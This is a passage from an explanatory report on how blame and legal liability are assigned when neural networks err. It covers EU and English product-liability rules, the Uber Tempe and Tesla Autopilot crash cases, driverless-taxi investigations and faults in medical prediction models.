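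Neither condition requires an explanation of every output. An engineer can meet the tracing condition if she knows how often the network fails, where its limits are and what happens when it is wrong. Verdicchio and Perin (2022) combine meaningful control with due diligence in their analysis of doctors who use AI, and argue against fully automated systems in medicine. Adding due diligence is useful because it covers what people did before the system produced its output, when they still had time to think.

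### What a better explanation would change

How much a better explanation would help depends on what is missing. Some philosophers divide the responsibility gap into four:

| Gap | What is missing | Effect of a better explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody who deserves blame | Matters mainly if people could have had it before the harm |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own part in what the system did | Helps directly |
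| Public accountability | Officials who can answer to citizens for their use of the system | Helps if they are free to disclose it |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able to carry it out | Shows them what to watch for, but doesn't give anyone the duty |

*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes a simpler division into epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. The names suggest that an explanation can supply knowledge but not control. Even a perfect explanation of the warning on her screen would not let the operator do more in two seconds. Nor would an explanation of a weapon's choice of target let an officer recall the weapon.

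Berber and Srećković also object, comparing networks with human judges. Nobody can inspect every step in a judge's brain either, but if a judge makes an unfair decision, everyone knows whose decision it was. With a network, many people contributed to the system, but none of them made that particular decision. A faithful account of the network's calculation wouldn't change this, because it would describe weights and readings rather than what the developer, owner and technician had agreed to do.

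Blame also depends on when an explanation becomes available. Suppose engineers discover a year after the accident that the network relied almost entirely on sensor b. This doesn't change what anyone knew when the factory installed the network, so it is relevant to blame only if the makers could and should have run the same analysis at the time. As methods improve and become cheaper, makers will find it harder to excuse not using them. They can therefore be to blame for a future accident even if they would have been blameless for the same accident in the past.

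An explanation can also clear people of blame. In the original accident, the investigators know that drift in sensor b caused the warning. But if the technician calibrated the sensor on schedule and it drifted the next day in a way nobody had seen before, the investigators can explain every step of the error without finding anyone at fault.

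## How courts assign liability when the cause inside the network is unknown

A court must decide a claim even if nobody understands the network involved. If the evidence doesn't settle a disputed point, the party that had to prove it loses. The outcome can therefore depend as much on who has the burden of proof as on what engineers discover about the error.

Suppose a factory fits an old machine with a warning system that contains a large neural network. The maker advertises that the system detected 40 of the 50 faults in its tests. A worn bearing then breaks without warning, and a piece of metal injures a worker. Nobody can say why the network missed the fault. A sensor may have given a wrong reading, or the network may have learned a poor rule for worn bearings. The network may also be as good as advertised, with this fault among the 20% it misses. The worker sues the system's maker.

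### Negligence

In England, according to Arnold & Porter (2023), a claimant in negligence has to prove duty, breach and causation. Duty is unlikely to be in dispute here, because a company that sells safety equipment knows that people will rely on it.

Whether the maker took reasonable care depends on what its staff did, which the worker can prove without understanding the network's weights. Suppose only two of the 50 test faults were worn bearings, although worn bearings cause a third of all breakdowns in such machines. An expert who reads the test report can call that careless, but only the maker has the report. If the tests were thorough, the claim fails even if the network has a serious flaw.

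Causation is harder to prove, because the worker has to show what would have happened if the maker had been careful. A careful maker would have sold a different network, and even a faithful explanation of this network's output doesn't show whether the different one would have given a warning. Engineers could investigate this by adding recordings of worn bearings to the training data, retraining the network 100 times with different random starting weights, and running each version on the readings from the accident.

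An English civil court treats a fact as proved if it is more likely than not to be true. If 70 of the 100 versions give a warning, the worker has a good argument, though a judge may doubt that such a percentage can prove what caused a single accident. If only 40 do, she probably gets nothing, even though more careful work might well have prevented her injury. She also has to show that a warning would have given her time to get out of the way. The experiment needs the maker's training data, a lot of computing power and a log of the readings.

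The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes statements on how English law is likely to deal with new technology, thinks existing law can handle many cases involving AI. It invited comments on a draft statement until 13 February 2026. According to Mondaq's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Consults On Draft Legal Statement*, the draft starts from the premise that an AI system isn't a legal person, so courts must attribute any liability to people or companies by ordinary principles. The Taskforce suggests that negligence cases may be rare and expects contracts to settle many commercial disputes, but the worker has no contract with the maker.

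The draft defines AI partly by the opacity of its reasoning, but flexible legal principles don't give a claimant the evidence she lacks. APIL, an association of injury lawyers, criticises a legal statement, apparently this draft, for not considering that problem. In its example, a fridge overheats and catches fire after a software update. The injured person has the fridge but probably can't access the software to check it for a defect.

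### What makes a network defective

Under strict liability, it doesn't matter how careful the maker was. The EU has rewritten its strict liability rules for products in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which member states must turn into national law by 9 December 2026. The claimant still has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage.

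The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and the old rules apply to earlier products. The directive originally gave the date as 9 December, which would have left products placed on the market that day under neither set of rules. A correction published in May 2026 closed this gap. If the factory's warning system went on sale in 2024, the worker has to rely on the old rules.

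The directive's definition of a product includes software, so it covers a network supplied either in a physical item or as a download. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) adds that cloud services are covered too. Free and open-source software is exempt if people develop or supply it outside a commercial activity.

If one company trained the network and another built it into the warning system, both can be liable for a defect in the network. The worker can then claim the full sum from either company, and the two divide the cost between themselves. She doesn't have to find out what each company knew, which is often the hardest part of assigning blame. She can't use the directive against the factory if it only bought and used the system, but a factory that developed the system for its own use counts as the manufacturer.

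A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. One unexplained miss doesn't prove a defect. The court has to consider all the circumstances, including how the maker presented the product, how people could be expected to use it, and whether it can keep learning after sale. If a product is meant to prevent damage, the court also considers its failure to do so. This favours the worker, but the maker can reply that it never promised to detect every fault.

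Suppose experts test the network on 200 recordings of worn bearings and it misses 90, or 45%, although the maker advertised a miss rate of 20%. This is good evidence of a defect, and the experts can get it without explaining any of the network's outputs. If they had found only that a newer network detects more faults, the evidence would be weaker, because a better product doesn't by itself make an older one defective.

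The missing explanation matters more when the worker has to link the defect to her injury. A network that met the advertised rate would have missed about 40 of the 200 recordings. If those 40 are among the 90 that this network missed, the defect accounts for 50 of the 90 misses, or 56%, and the 40 would have happened anyway. The test can't show whether the worker's accident belongs with the 50 or the 40. A court that asks whether the defect more likely than not caused the injury might accept 56%, since it is slightly over half. If the network had missed 70 recordings, the defect would account for only 30 of them, or 43%, and the same court would reject the claim.

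A maker isn't liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence covers failures that no known test would have revealed. Here, a run of 200 recordings was enough to discover the defect, so the maker can't rely on the defence just because nobody can explain why the network misses so many worn bearings. The standard is objective, so it doesn't help the maker that its own engineers never ran the test. Member states may also keep or introduce rules that remove this defence.

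Makers of most products can also escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. This defence isn't available for software under the maker's control, including updates. If the maker retrains the network every month and one version stops detecting worn bearings, the maker is liable for that version as well.

### Getting the evidence from the maker

Under Article 9 of the European Union directive, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The worker could ask for the test report, the log of readings, the network itself and complaints from other customers. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also order the maker to present the evidence in a way that is easy to understand, if the cost and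 effort are reasonable.

The maker only has to disclose what it has. If its engineers don't know why the network missed the fault, the court can't order them to explain it. They could compute an attribution, but Günther and colleagues proved that an attribution without a statement of how far it holds may reveal almost nothing about the network. The worker would do better to ask for the network and the log, so that her experts can rerun the network.

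A maker can't disclose a log it never kept. The EU's AI Act will reduce this problem by requiring high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and their makers and users to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If the warning system counts as high-risk, the worker has a better chance of finding out what happened, though the Act doesn't guarantee that the log will contain every sensor reading. The directive gives her three years to sue from when she knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and who is liable, so the log may be gone unless her lawyer asks for it early.

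Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions about them, such as a refusal of credit based on an AI system's output. Whoever used the system to make the decision must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right probably doesn't help the worker, because the warning system failed to detect a fault in a machine and nobody used its output to make a decision about her.

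The directive's rules on evidence apply only to claims about defective products. If the worker sues the factory for using the system carelessly, she must rely on national law. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help with such claims but has since withdrawn it. According to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, the directive would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in fault-based claims for damage caused by AI.

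### The presumptions in Article 10

Even with the maker's records, the worker may be unable to prove a defect or its link to her injury. Article 10 therefore lists situations in which the court must presume one or both, unless the maker shows otherwise.

| What the court presumes | When | In the worker's case |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | The maker fails to disclose relevant evidence | The maker withholds its results for worn bearings |
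| Defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The system lacks a self-test that the law requires |
| Defect | An obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances | Hard to show, because some misses are normal |
| Causal link | The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | An injury after a missed fault is typical |
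| Defect, causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that what she alleges is likely | The network is too complex for her experts to find the cause |

Once the worker has proved that the network misses too many worn bearings, the court presumes that this caused her injury. The maker then has to show that an acceptable network would have missed the fault too. With the 70 misses in 200, this presumption of a causal link could let her win a claim she would have lost on the percentages alone.

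The last row of the table is meant for cases like hers. The directive gives "technical or scientific complexity" as an example of an excessive difficulty, and a network with millions of weights is an obvious candidate. But she also has to show that a defect or causal link is likely, for example by pointing to the 45% miss rate. If she shows only that nobody can explain the miss, her claim fails, because the miss could fall within the 20% miss rate that the maker advertised.

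Article 10 doesn't define how probable "likely" is. The presumption makes the biggest difference in courts that normally require near certainty, because where the standard is "more likely than not", a claimant who shows that a defect is likely may have proved it without the presumption.

The maker can rebut any of these presumptions without explaining the network. Suppose its engineers show that one of the factory's sensors had drifted, and that the network gives a warning when rerun with the correct reading. If they have also proved that the network gives a warning for every reading in a range that includes the correct one, the result doesn't depend on a single run. This evidence suggests that the sensor was at fault.

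The worker could still reply that makers of warning systems know that sensors drift. The court must consider the foreseeable effects of other products used with the system, so a system that fails under ordinary drift may itself be defective.

### The proposals for England and Wales

The new directive doesn't apply in Great Britain, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still governs strict liability, but Northern Ireland has to implement it (Mondaq, *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?*, 2026). The 1987 Act defines a product as "any goods or electricity", so it is doubtful whether a downloaded network counts as one.

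On 8 October 2026, the Law Commission, the independent body that recommends law reform in England and Wales, opened a consultation on replacing these rules as part of its *Product liability* project. It proposes to include software and AI systems in the definition of a product. It also notes that the few reported cases suggest claimants struggle to prove defect and causation when the facts are technical. Hausfeld, a law firm that represents claimants, says claims under the Act have become so difficult that people are returning to negligence and contract claims, even though the Act was supposed to solve the problems with those claims.

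An earlier Law Commission discussion paper raised the possibility of "liability gaps", in which no person or company is liable for harm that an AI system causes. According to the law firm Wiggin, the paper also discussed the difficulty of proving causation and what a defendant knew. The new proposals partly address these problems by changing what happens in cases of exceptional evidential difficulty.

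Legal 500's *AI, Apps, And Algorithms* (2026) describes a mechanism that would let the defendant either accept the alleged defect, with damages starting at 50% and open to adjustment, or try to rebut a presumption of defect. The conditions for using it include an arguable case and facts that aren't fanciful. The presumption would apply only if the defendant has an information advantage and it is fair to give them the burden of proof.

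Suppose the worker's injury is worth £200,000 in damages. If the maker accepts the defect, damages start at £100,000. If it contests the defect with a 70% chance of success, it can expect to pay £60,000, leaving aside legal costs, so it will probably contest. With a 10% chance of success, the expected payment is £180,000, and accepting saves the maker £80,000. The discount is worth most to makers who know that the evidence is against them. The court would have to use its power to adjust the damages to correct for this, or a maker with a damning test report could pay half of what it owes.

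Even if the maker accepted that its network was defective because it misses too many worn bearings, it could still argue that a better network would have missed this one. The worker would again have only the 56% or the 43% to rely on. The Law Commission asks for views on a presumption of causation but doesn't propose one. In the EU, the court would presume the causal link once the worker had established the defect.

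Another proposal, described in a Mondaq article, might help her more in proving the defect. It lists seven principles, any one of which would show that a product is less safe than people are entitled to expect. One applies if the maker could reasonably have removed or greatly reduced the risk without compromising the product's benefits. Another applies if the product was materially riskier than others then available with comparable or greater benefits. If a rival system on sale at the time misses only 30 of the same 200 recordings and is otherwise as good, the worker has evidence of a defect without needing to know how the network works inside. The article expresses doubt that courts could treat each principle as sufficient without undermining the existing test, which considers all the circumstances together.

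These proposals aren't law. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Law Commission expects to publish its final report late that year. The government then decides whether to legislate.

### Whether makers would pay for harm they didn't cause

Companies object that rules like these make them pay for accidents that their products didn't cause. Freshfields, a law firm that advises businesses, told the Law Commission that overly dramatic reforms in favour of claimants would burden businesses and make the UK less attractive for investment and innovation.

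This objection has some force when nobody can find the cause. If 100 workers suffer equally serious injuries in similar accidents, and a defect caused 40 of those injuries, the makers ought to pay a total of 40 times the damages for one injury, even though nobody can tell which 40 the defect caused.

| Rule | Makers pay in total | The 40 injured by a defect receive | The other 60 receive |
|---|---|---|---|
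| Each worker must prove a defect | 0 | nothing | nothing |
| Courts presume a defect, and no maker can rebut it | 100 | full damages | full damages |
| Makers accept the defect and pay half | 50 | half | half |

Paying each worker half brings the total closest to the harm that the defects caused, but all 100 workers receive the wrong amount. A presumption compensates all 40 workers whom a defect injured, but it also requires the makers to pay 60 workers they owe nothing. Leaving the burden of proof on the workers is no more neutral, because the 40 then bear losses that the defects caused.

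The usual reply is that manufacturers hold the evidence. Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026) quotes two older reasons for strict liability that support this reply. Injured people struggle to obtain evidence, and manufacturers can usually absorb losses better by insuring themselves or spreading the cost over their customers.

This reply is only partly right for a neural network. The maker has the weights, but it may know no better than the worker why the network missed the fault. It does have the training data and test results, and it decided what the system would record. Suppose these records let makers rebut the presumption in 45 of the 60 accidents without a defect. They would then pay 55 claims instead of 100, and the 40 workers with valid claims would still receive full damages. A presumption is therefore easiest to defend when the maker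 could have kept evidence that would clear it of liability. The presumption also gives makers a reason to keep that evidence.

In some cases even good records won't reveal the cause. The argument about evidence then gives no reason to put the loss on the maker, which leaves only the argument about who can best bear it. The presumption in the English proposal might not apply in such cases, because it requires the defendant to have an advantage in information, and a maker could argue that it doesn't understand the network either. The worker would have to reply that the maker's test results and training data are enough of an advantage. In the EU, the court considers how hard it is for the worker to prove her claim, so the presumption could still apply even if the maker doesn't know the cause.

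## Errors in transport

Investigators can establish much about an automated vehicle's crash without explaining a network's output, because the vehicle usually records what its sensors detected and what the software did next. Public bodies also publish the findings of their investigations.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was using the SUV to test its automated driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. It looks for causes rather than assigning blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

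The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) relies heavily on the system's log:

| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the left lane |
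| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the SUV's path |

Uber's system first detected the woman walking across the road when the SUV was about 350 feet away. To predict her path, it needed her speed and direction, which it calculated by comparing her positions over time. But whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so after each change it treated her as a new object. When an object in a lane stayed classified as a vehicle or bicycle for long enough, the software assumed it would follow that lane.

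The software also was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The NTSB blames this omission for the failure to classify her as a pedestrian, and adds that identifying objects is difficult for any automated driving system. This explains the design but leaves open what happened inside the classifier. It was still enough to identify a remedy, because software that kept her earlier positions could have detected that she was crossing even while misclassifying her.

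### Braking, replay and the operator

The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's software then suppressed braking for one second without alerting the operator, a delay meant to avoid violent manoeuvres after false alarms. It was designed to then brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision, and otherwise to sound an alert and slow the SUV gradually. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

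The SUV was travelling at a logged 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s) and was about 22 m from the woman when the emergency began. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², at which stopping from that speed takes 19.3² / (2 · 7), or about 27 m. It also limited the build-up of braking to 5 m/s³, so reaching 7 m/s² would have taken 1.4 seconds. With both limits but without the one-second delay, the SUV would still have hit her at over 30 mph, compared with the actual 39 mph. The system lost more time in the 4.4 seconds before the emergency, when the software kept losing track of her movement.

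Investigators also had simulations of the crash, including one that Uber ran with software from September 2018. In that simulation, the software classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time to avoid hitting her. Uber had changed several things by then, so the simulation can't show which change prevented the collision.

Uber had switched off Volvo's collision-avoidance system during automated driving because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other and the two systems' braking commands could conflict. Volvo simulated how its system would have responded, varying the woman's movement in 20 ways. The SUV missed her in 17 simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, and both companies had an interest in the results. But Thatcham Research, a British testing centre, repeated the scenario on a closed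 course with a dummy and a bicycle, and the Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. A camera recorded her looking down for about a third of the time the SUV was moving on public roads, including most of the last six seconds. The NTSB found that she had a clear view of the woman and would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften the impact if she had been watching the road. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

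The NTSB also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing causes. Uber had removed the second operator from its test vehicles a few months earlier and rarely checked the camera recordings of operators. Its vehicles had driven that route about 50,000 times, and it trained operators to expect pedestrians away from crosswalks. The company therefore had good reason to foresee this kind of failure, although nobody could have predicted the sequence of classifications in the log.

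Prosecutors nevertheless charged only the operator, Rafaela Vasquez. In 2019, a county attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

The idea of a moral crumple zone only partly fits this outcome. Vasquez had a clear view of the road and broke a company rule against using a phone, so she was much better placed to prevent the harm than an operator with two seconds to judge an unexplained warning. But the NTSB describes long periods of distraction as a typical effect of supervising automation, and it was Uber's job to plan for that.

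### The crash and the verdict in *Benavides v. Tesla*

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed but requires the driver to pay attention. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using it in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), his Model S went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

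In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and wasn't a defendant. Tesla's share of the compensation was more than $42 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. In most states, a driver found 67% responsible would have received nothing.

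One dispute was about where McGee could use Autopilot. Tesla instructed drivers to use it only on divided, limited-access highways without stop signs or crossing traffic, but McGee could activate it on a two-lane county road. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have used geofencing, which checks the car's location and blocks a function outside approved roads.

Tesla (2025) replied in a post-trial motion that more than 70 models had driver-assistance systems at the time and only one, a Cadillac, used geofencing. Unlike Autopilot, the Cadillac's system let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Tesla also argued that geofencing was of little use for a system that followed lane markings instead of a map, and that drivers should decide where to use the system.

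The parties also disagreed about how closely the car should have monitored McGee. Autopilot measured force on the steering wheel to check whether the driver was paying attention. Drivers who ignored its warnings got a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot until they shifted into park and back into drive. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment Opinion* reports that McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, including one on the day of the crash. An expert for the plaintiffs thought that a longer lockout would have prevented the crash.

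Tesla answered that McGee's hands were on the wheel for at least the last 20 seconds and that he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. McGee also admitted that he would have stopped if he had been watching the road. Tesla therefore regards him as the sole cause. The plaintiffs' case required the jury to consider what he would have done if Autopilot had been unavailable or had demanded more attention. Engineers can't settle that question by running the network again, because it concerns McGee's behaviour.

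Tesla argued that it had clearly and repeatedly warned of Autopilot's limits and that McGee neither read nor followed the warnings. Curley (2026), in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, reports that the plaintiffs maintain he was misled about Autopilot's safety. Their evidence included public statements by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, about what its cars could do. A driver who believes such statements may not take a warning in the manual seriously.

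### Whether the verdict depended on explaining the network

The plaintiffs also argued that the car should have braked by itself. Tesla acknowledged in its motion that the Model S detected the parked SUV and correctly identified it as a hazard outside its lane. The detection came from "shadow mode", software that gathers data for future functions but can't brake or steer. The dispute was therefore about whether Tesla should have let such detections trigger the brakes. Tesla said this would have made cars brake for hazards that didn't exist, and that no car sold in 2019 could have avoided the crash at that speed with the driver pressing the accelerator.

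The jury could decide these points without knowing why a network produced a particular output. The geofencing argument depended on evidence about the road and what Autopilot allowed, and the monitoring argument on McGee's record of strikeouts. The court had dismissed a manufacturing-defect claim before trial, according to WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, an analysis by a defence-side law firm. The remaining defect claims concerned the design of the car model rather than a fault in McGee's car.

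In the case against Tesla, records mattered more than explanations. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of withholding or destroying data from the car. Tesla says the judge found no bad faith and no harm to the plaintiffs' case, but still let the jury hear about the dispute, which Tesla calls prejudicial. A jury may well become suspicious of a company that controls the only copy of the evidence, even if it has done nothing wrong.

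The verdict offers little guidance for a harder case, in which an attentive driver uses a system on an approved road and it steers into a lorry that it has mistaken for a bridge. Neither geofencing nor better monitoring would have prevented the crash. The victim would have to show that the network makes such mistakes too often or that the maker should have added another safeguard.

### The state of the appeal

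In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She said that the evidence "more than supported" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla had objected to any punitive damages, arguing that it hadn't shown what Florida law calls "reckless disregard for human life" (The Daily Record, *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*, 2026).

Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit court. Curley (2026) reported on 9 November 2026 that Tesla was urging the court to vacate the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash. The plaintiffs had told the court in September that the jury heard enough evidence that the car had defects and the driver was misled.

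Tesla's earlier motion also relied on a Florida law that caps punitive damages at three times the compensation. Tesla was ordered to pay $42.3 million in compensation, so the cap would reduce the punitive award to about $127 million and the total to about $169 million. Even a partial success could therefore save Tesla more than $70 million without changing the finding that it was partly responsible.

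Outside groups disagree about how the verdict would affect other makers. Kang (2026) reports in *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say* that business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce told the court the verdict could discourage innovation. Curley (2026) reports in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* that an association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability encourages companies to make safer products. Both effects are possible. Makers have a reason to add a cheap safeguard if they are liable for omitting it, but liability for accidents that no available safeguard could prevent mostly makes the product more expensive.

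### Naming the responsible party in advance

The authorities divided responsibility after both crashes, but Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns some responsibility before a vehicle goes on the road. A company, which the Act calls the authorised self-driving entity, must apply for authorisation, show that the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, and take responsibility for how it drives. The authorisation specifies where and in what circumstances the vehicle may drive itself. Ministers must set safety principles that aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

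Some authorised vehicles will need a user-in-charge, a person in the vehicle who can take over. Suppose such a vehicle is driving itself on a motorway and approaches roadworks that it can't handle:

1. While the vehicle drives itself, the user generally can't be prosecuted for the way it drives. If it speeds, regulators can take action against the company.
2. The vehicle issues a transition demand, a signal that the user must take control within a set period. It must continue to drive safely and legally during that period.
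3. The user becomes responsible for the driving on taking control, or when the period ends if she hasn't responded. The vehicle must still be able to deal safely with her failure to respond, for example by stopping.

The user remains responsible throughout for matters such as insurance and being fit to drive. Other vehicles will operate without a user-in-charge, and a licensed operator will be responsible for overseeing their journeys.

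This arrangement would have ruled out the handover in Tempe, where the alert left the operator 0.2 seconds to act. In *Benavides*, McGee would still have been the driver, because Autopilot requires constant supervision and so doesn't count as self-driving under the Act. But the Act restricts marketing that could make people believe such a car drives itself.

An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. If an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the injured person and may then try to recover the money from the maker. The victim doesn't have to prove a defect, but the insurer may face all the problems of product liability law. Naming the responsible company in advance doesn't establish that it deserves blame for a particular error. The government has planned to bring the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 fully into force in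 the second half of 2027.

### Investigations of driverless taxis

When a vehicle has no driver, investigators depend even more on how it behaves across many trips. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation of the taxi company Waymo in 2024 after reports of collisions and traffic violations. Waymo found that its cars had sometimes hit chains, gates and similar barriers. In May 2025 it recalled the software on 1,212 vehicles, having already installed a new version, and NHTSA closed the investigation in July. A pattern across several collisions was enough to identify a fault and test a remedy, and the recall didn't depend on a public explanation of any one output.

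Waymo had more difficulty with school buses. NHTSA opened another investigation in October 2025, after a video showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus in Atlanta that had its lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo recalled its software again that December because cars could slow down or stop for a bus and then drive past it. But the school district in Austin, Texas, reported further violations after an update meant to prevent them, and the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026. A company's belief that it has found the cause of an error is therefore weak evidence that the error is fixed until the corrected software has been used in the same situation many times.

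That month, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said that the car had braked from 17 mph to less than 6 mph before impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph, according to its model. NHTSA began to investigate whether the car had been driving carefully enough near a school at drop-off time. Waymo's comparison doesn't address this, because it starts when the child became visible, and a careful driver might already have been going more slowly by then.

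### A recorder for a robot's decisions

All these investigations depend on what the vehicle or its owner recorded. In 2017, the robotics researchers Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. It would record sensor data and relevant internal states so that investigators could reconstruct the robot's actions after an accident.

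The Tempe crash suggests that such a record should include the sequence of classifications, the predicted paths, the rule that suppressed braking and the video of the operator. Investigators needed all of these, and a final entry of "bicycle" alone would have explained little. To run the network again, they would also need the original sensor data and the exact version of the software. A recorder could continually overwrite old data and keep only the period around a crash, which would limit both storage and intrusion on privacy.

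A recorder would be more useful if someone other than the maker also held a copy of its data. Such a copy could have prevented much of the argument over Tesla's data.

### When a maker must enforce its limits

A maker that declares operating limits implies that its system can cope within them. The Tempe crash happened on a mapped route, on a dry road and below Uber's limit of 45 mph. Uber had set no limit for darkness. It could therefore blame the operator for not watching the road, but not for using the system in the wrong conditions.

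When a system is used outside its declared limits, more of the responsibility moves to a user who knew about the limits and ignored them. The maker still keeps some of it if it could foresee the misuse and easily prevent it. The jury's division of responsibility in *Benavides* is consistent with this, though juries don't give reasons and the appeal may change the result. American law does not yet have a general rule that a maker must block every use outside its declared limits.

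Enforcing an operating limit is most justified when the car can check it reliably before the system starts. Uber's software would not engage away from a mapped route, but the operator had to judge whether rain or snow was too heavy. Location is easier to check than weather, and if the system does not start, an attentive driver stays in control. If the car reaches a limit during a journey, it should instead warn the driver early and hand over control safely.

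Tesla objects that geofencing would deprive drivers of a safety feature on other roads. If Autopilot did reduce crashes on roads like the one in Key Largo, blocking it there would lead to more deaths. But Tesla's own instructions told drivers not to use it on such roads, so Tesla should have to produce evidence that allowing this was safer than blocking it. The people standing beside the parked SUV had no chance to read the instructions or refuse the risk. Where a maker knows that drivers often ignore a limit, and bystanders may be hurt as a result, a warning to the driver isn't an adequate substitute for a lock the maker could reasonably have installed.

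## Errors in medicine

Unlike a car crash, a wrong medical prediction may go unnoticed. If a network rates a patient as low-risk and she dies at home, her doctors may attribute the death to the disease. People therefore usually find faults in medical models only by looking for them.

### Two faults that good test results concealed

In the 1990s, American researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model learned that asthma lowered the risk. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues explained that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved many of them. *Artificial intelligence in modern clinical practice* instead describes the case as an error whose cause remained unclear to the physicians.

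Suppose 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die at home but only 5% die in intensive care, compared with 10% of other pneumonia patients. A model trained on hospital records gives the patients with asthma a 5% risk, and the prediction holds for new records from the same hospitals. It becomes wrong only when somebody acts on it and sends these patients home. Researchers noticed this problem because one of their models was a list of readable rules, and doctors knew that its rule linking asthma to a lower risk made no medical sense. A neural network trained on the same data was more accurate, but the team decided against using it because it might have learned the same rule and others that nobody had noticed.

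The other fault comes from combining images from several hospitals. Suppose hospital A contributes 1,000 chest X-rays, 300 of which show pneumonia, and hospital B contributes 1,000, of which 20 do. A network that detects only the hospital, perhaps from a marker in the corner of the image, can give every X-ray from A a higher score than any from B. It would then correctly rank a random pair of patients, one with pneumonia and one without, 76% of the time, counting ties as half, even though it does no better than guessing within either hospital.

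John Zech and colleagues reported in 2018 that neural networks trained to detect pneumonia generally did worse on X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied training data. They also trained a network to identify the hospital an X-ray came from, and it was almost always right. Testing a network on X-rays from another hospital can reveal such a drop in performance even if no one can explain how the network works.

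Heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most affected a model's output, may not reveal that the model is relying on the wrong evidence. *Who Is the Surgeon Now*, a review of AI in orthopaedics, warns that a hip-fracture model can look explainable while relying on things that merely accompany fractures.

### Heat maps and biased predictions

A 2023 randomized study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heat maps help clinicians notice such faults. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

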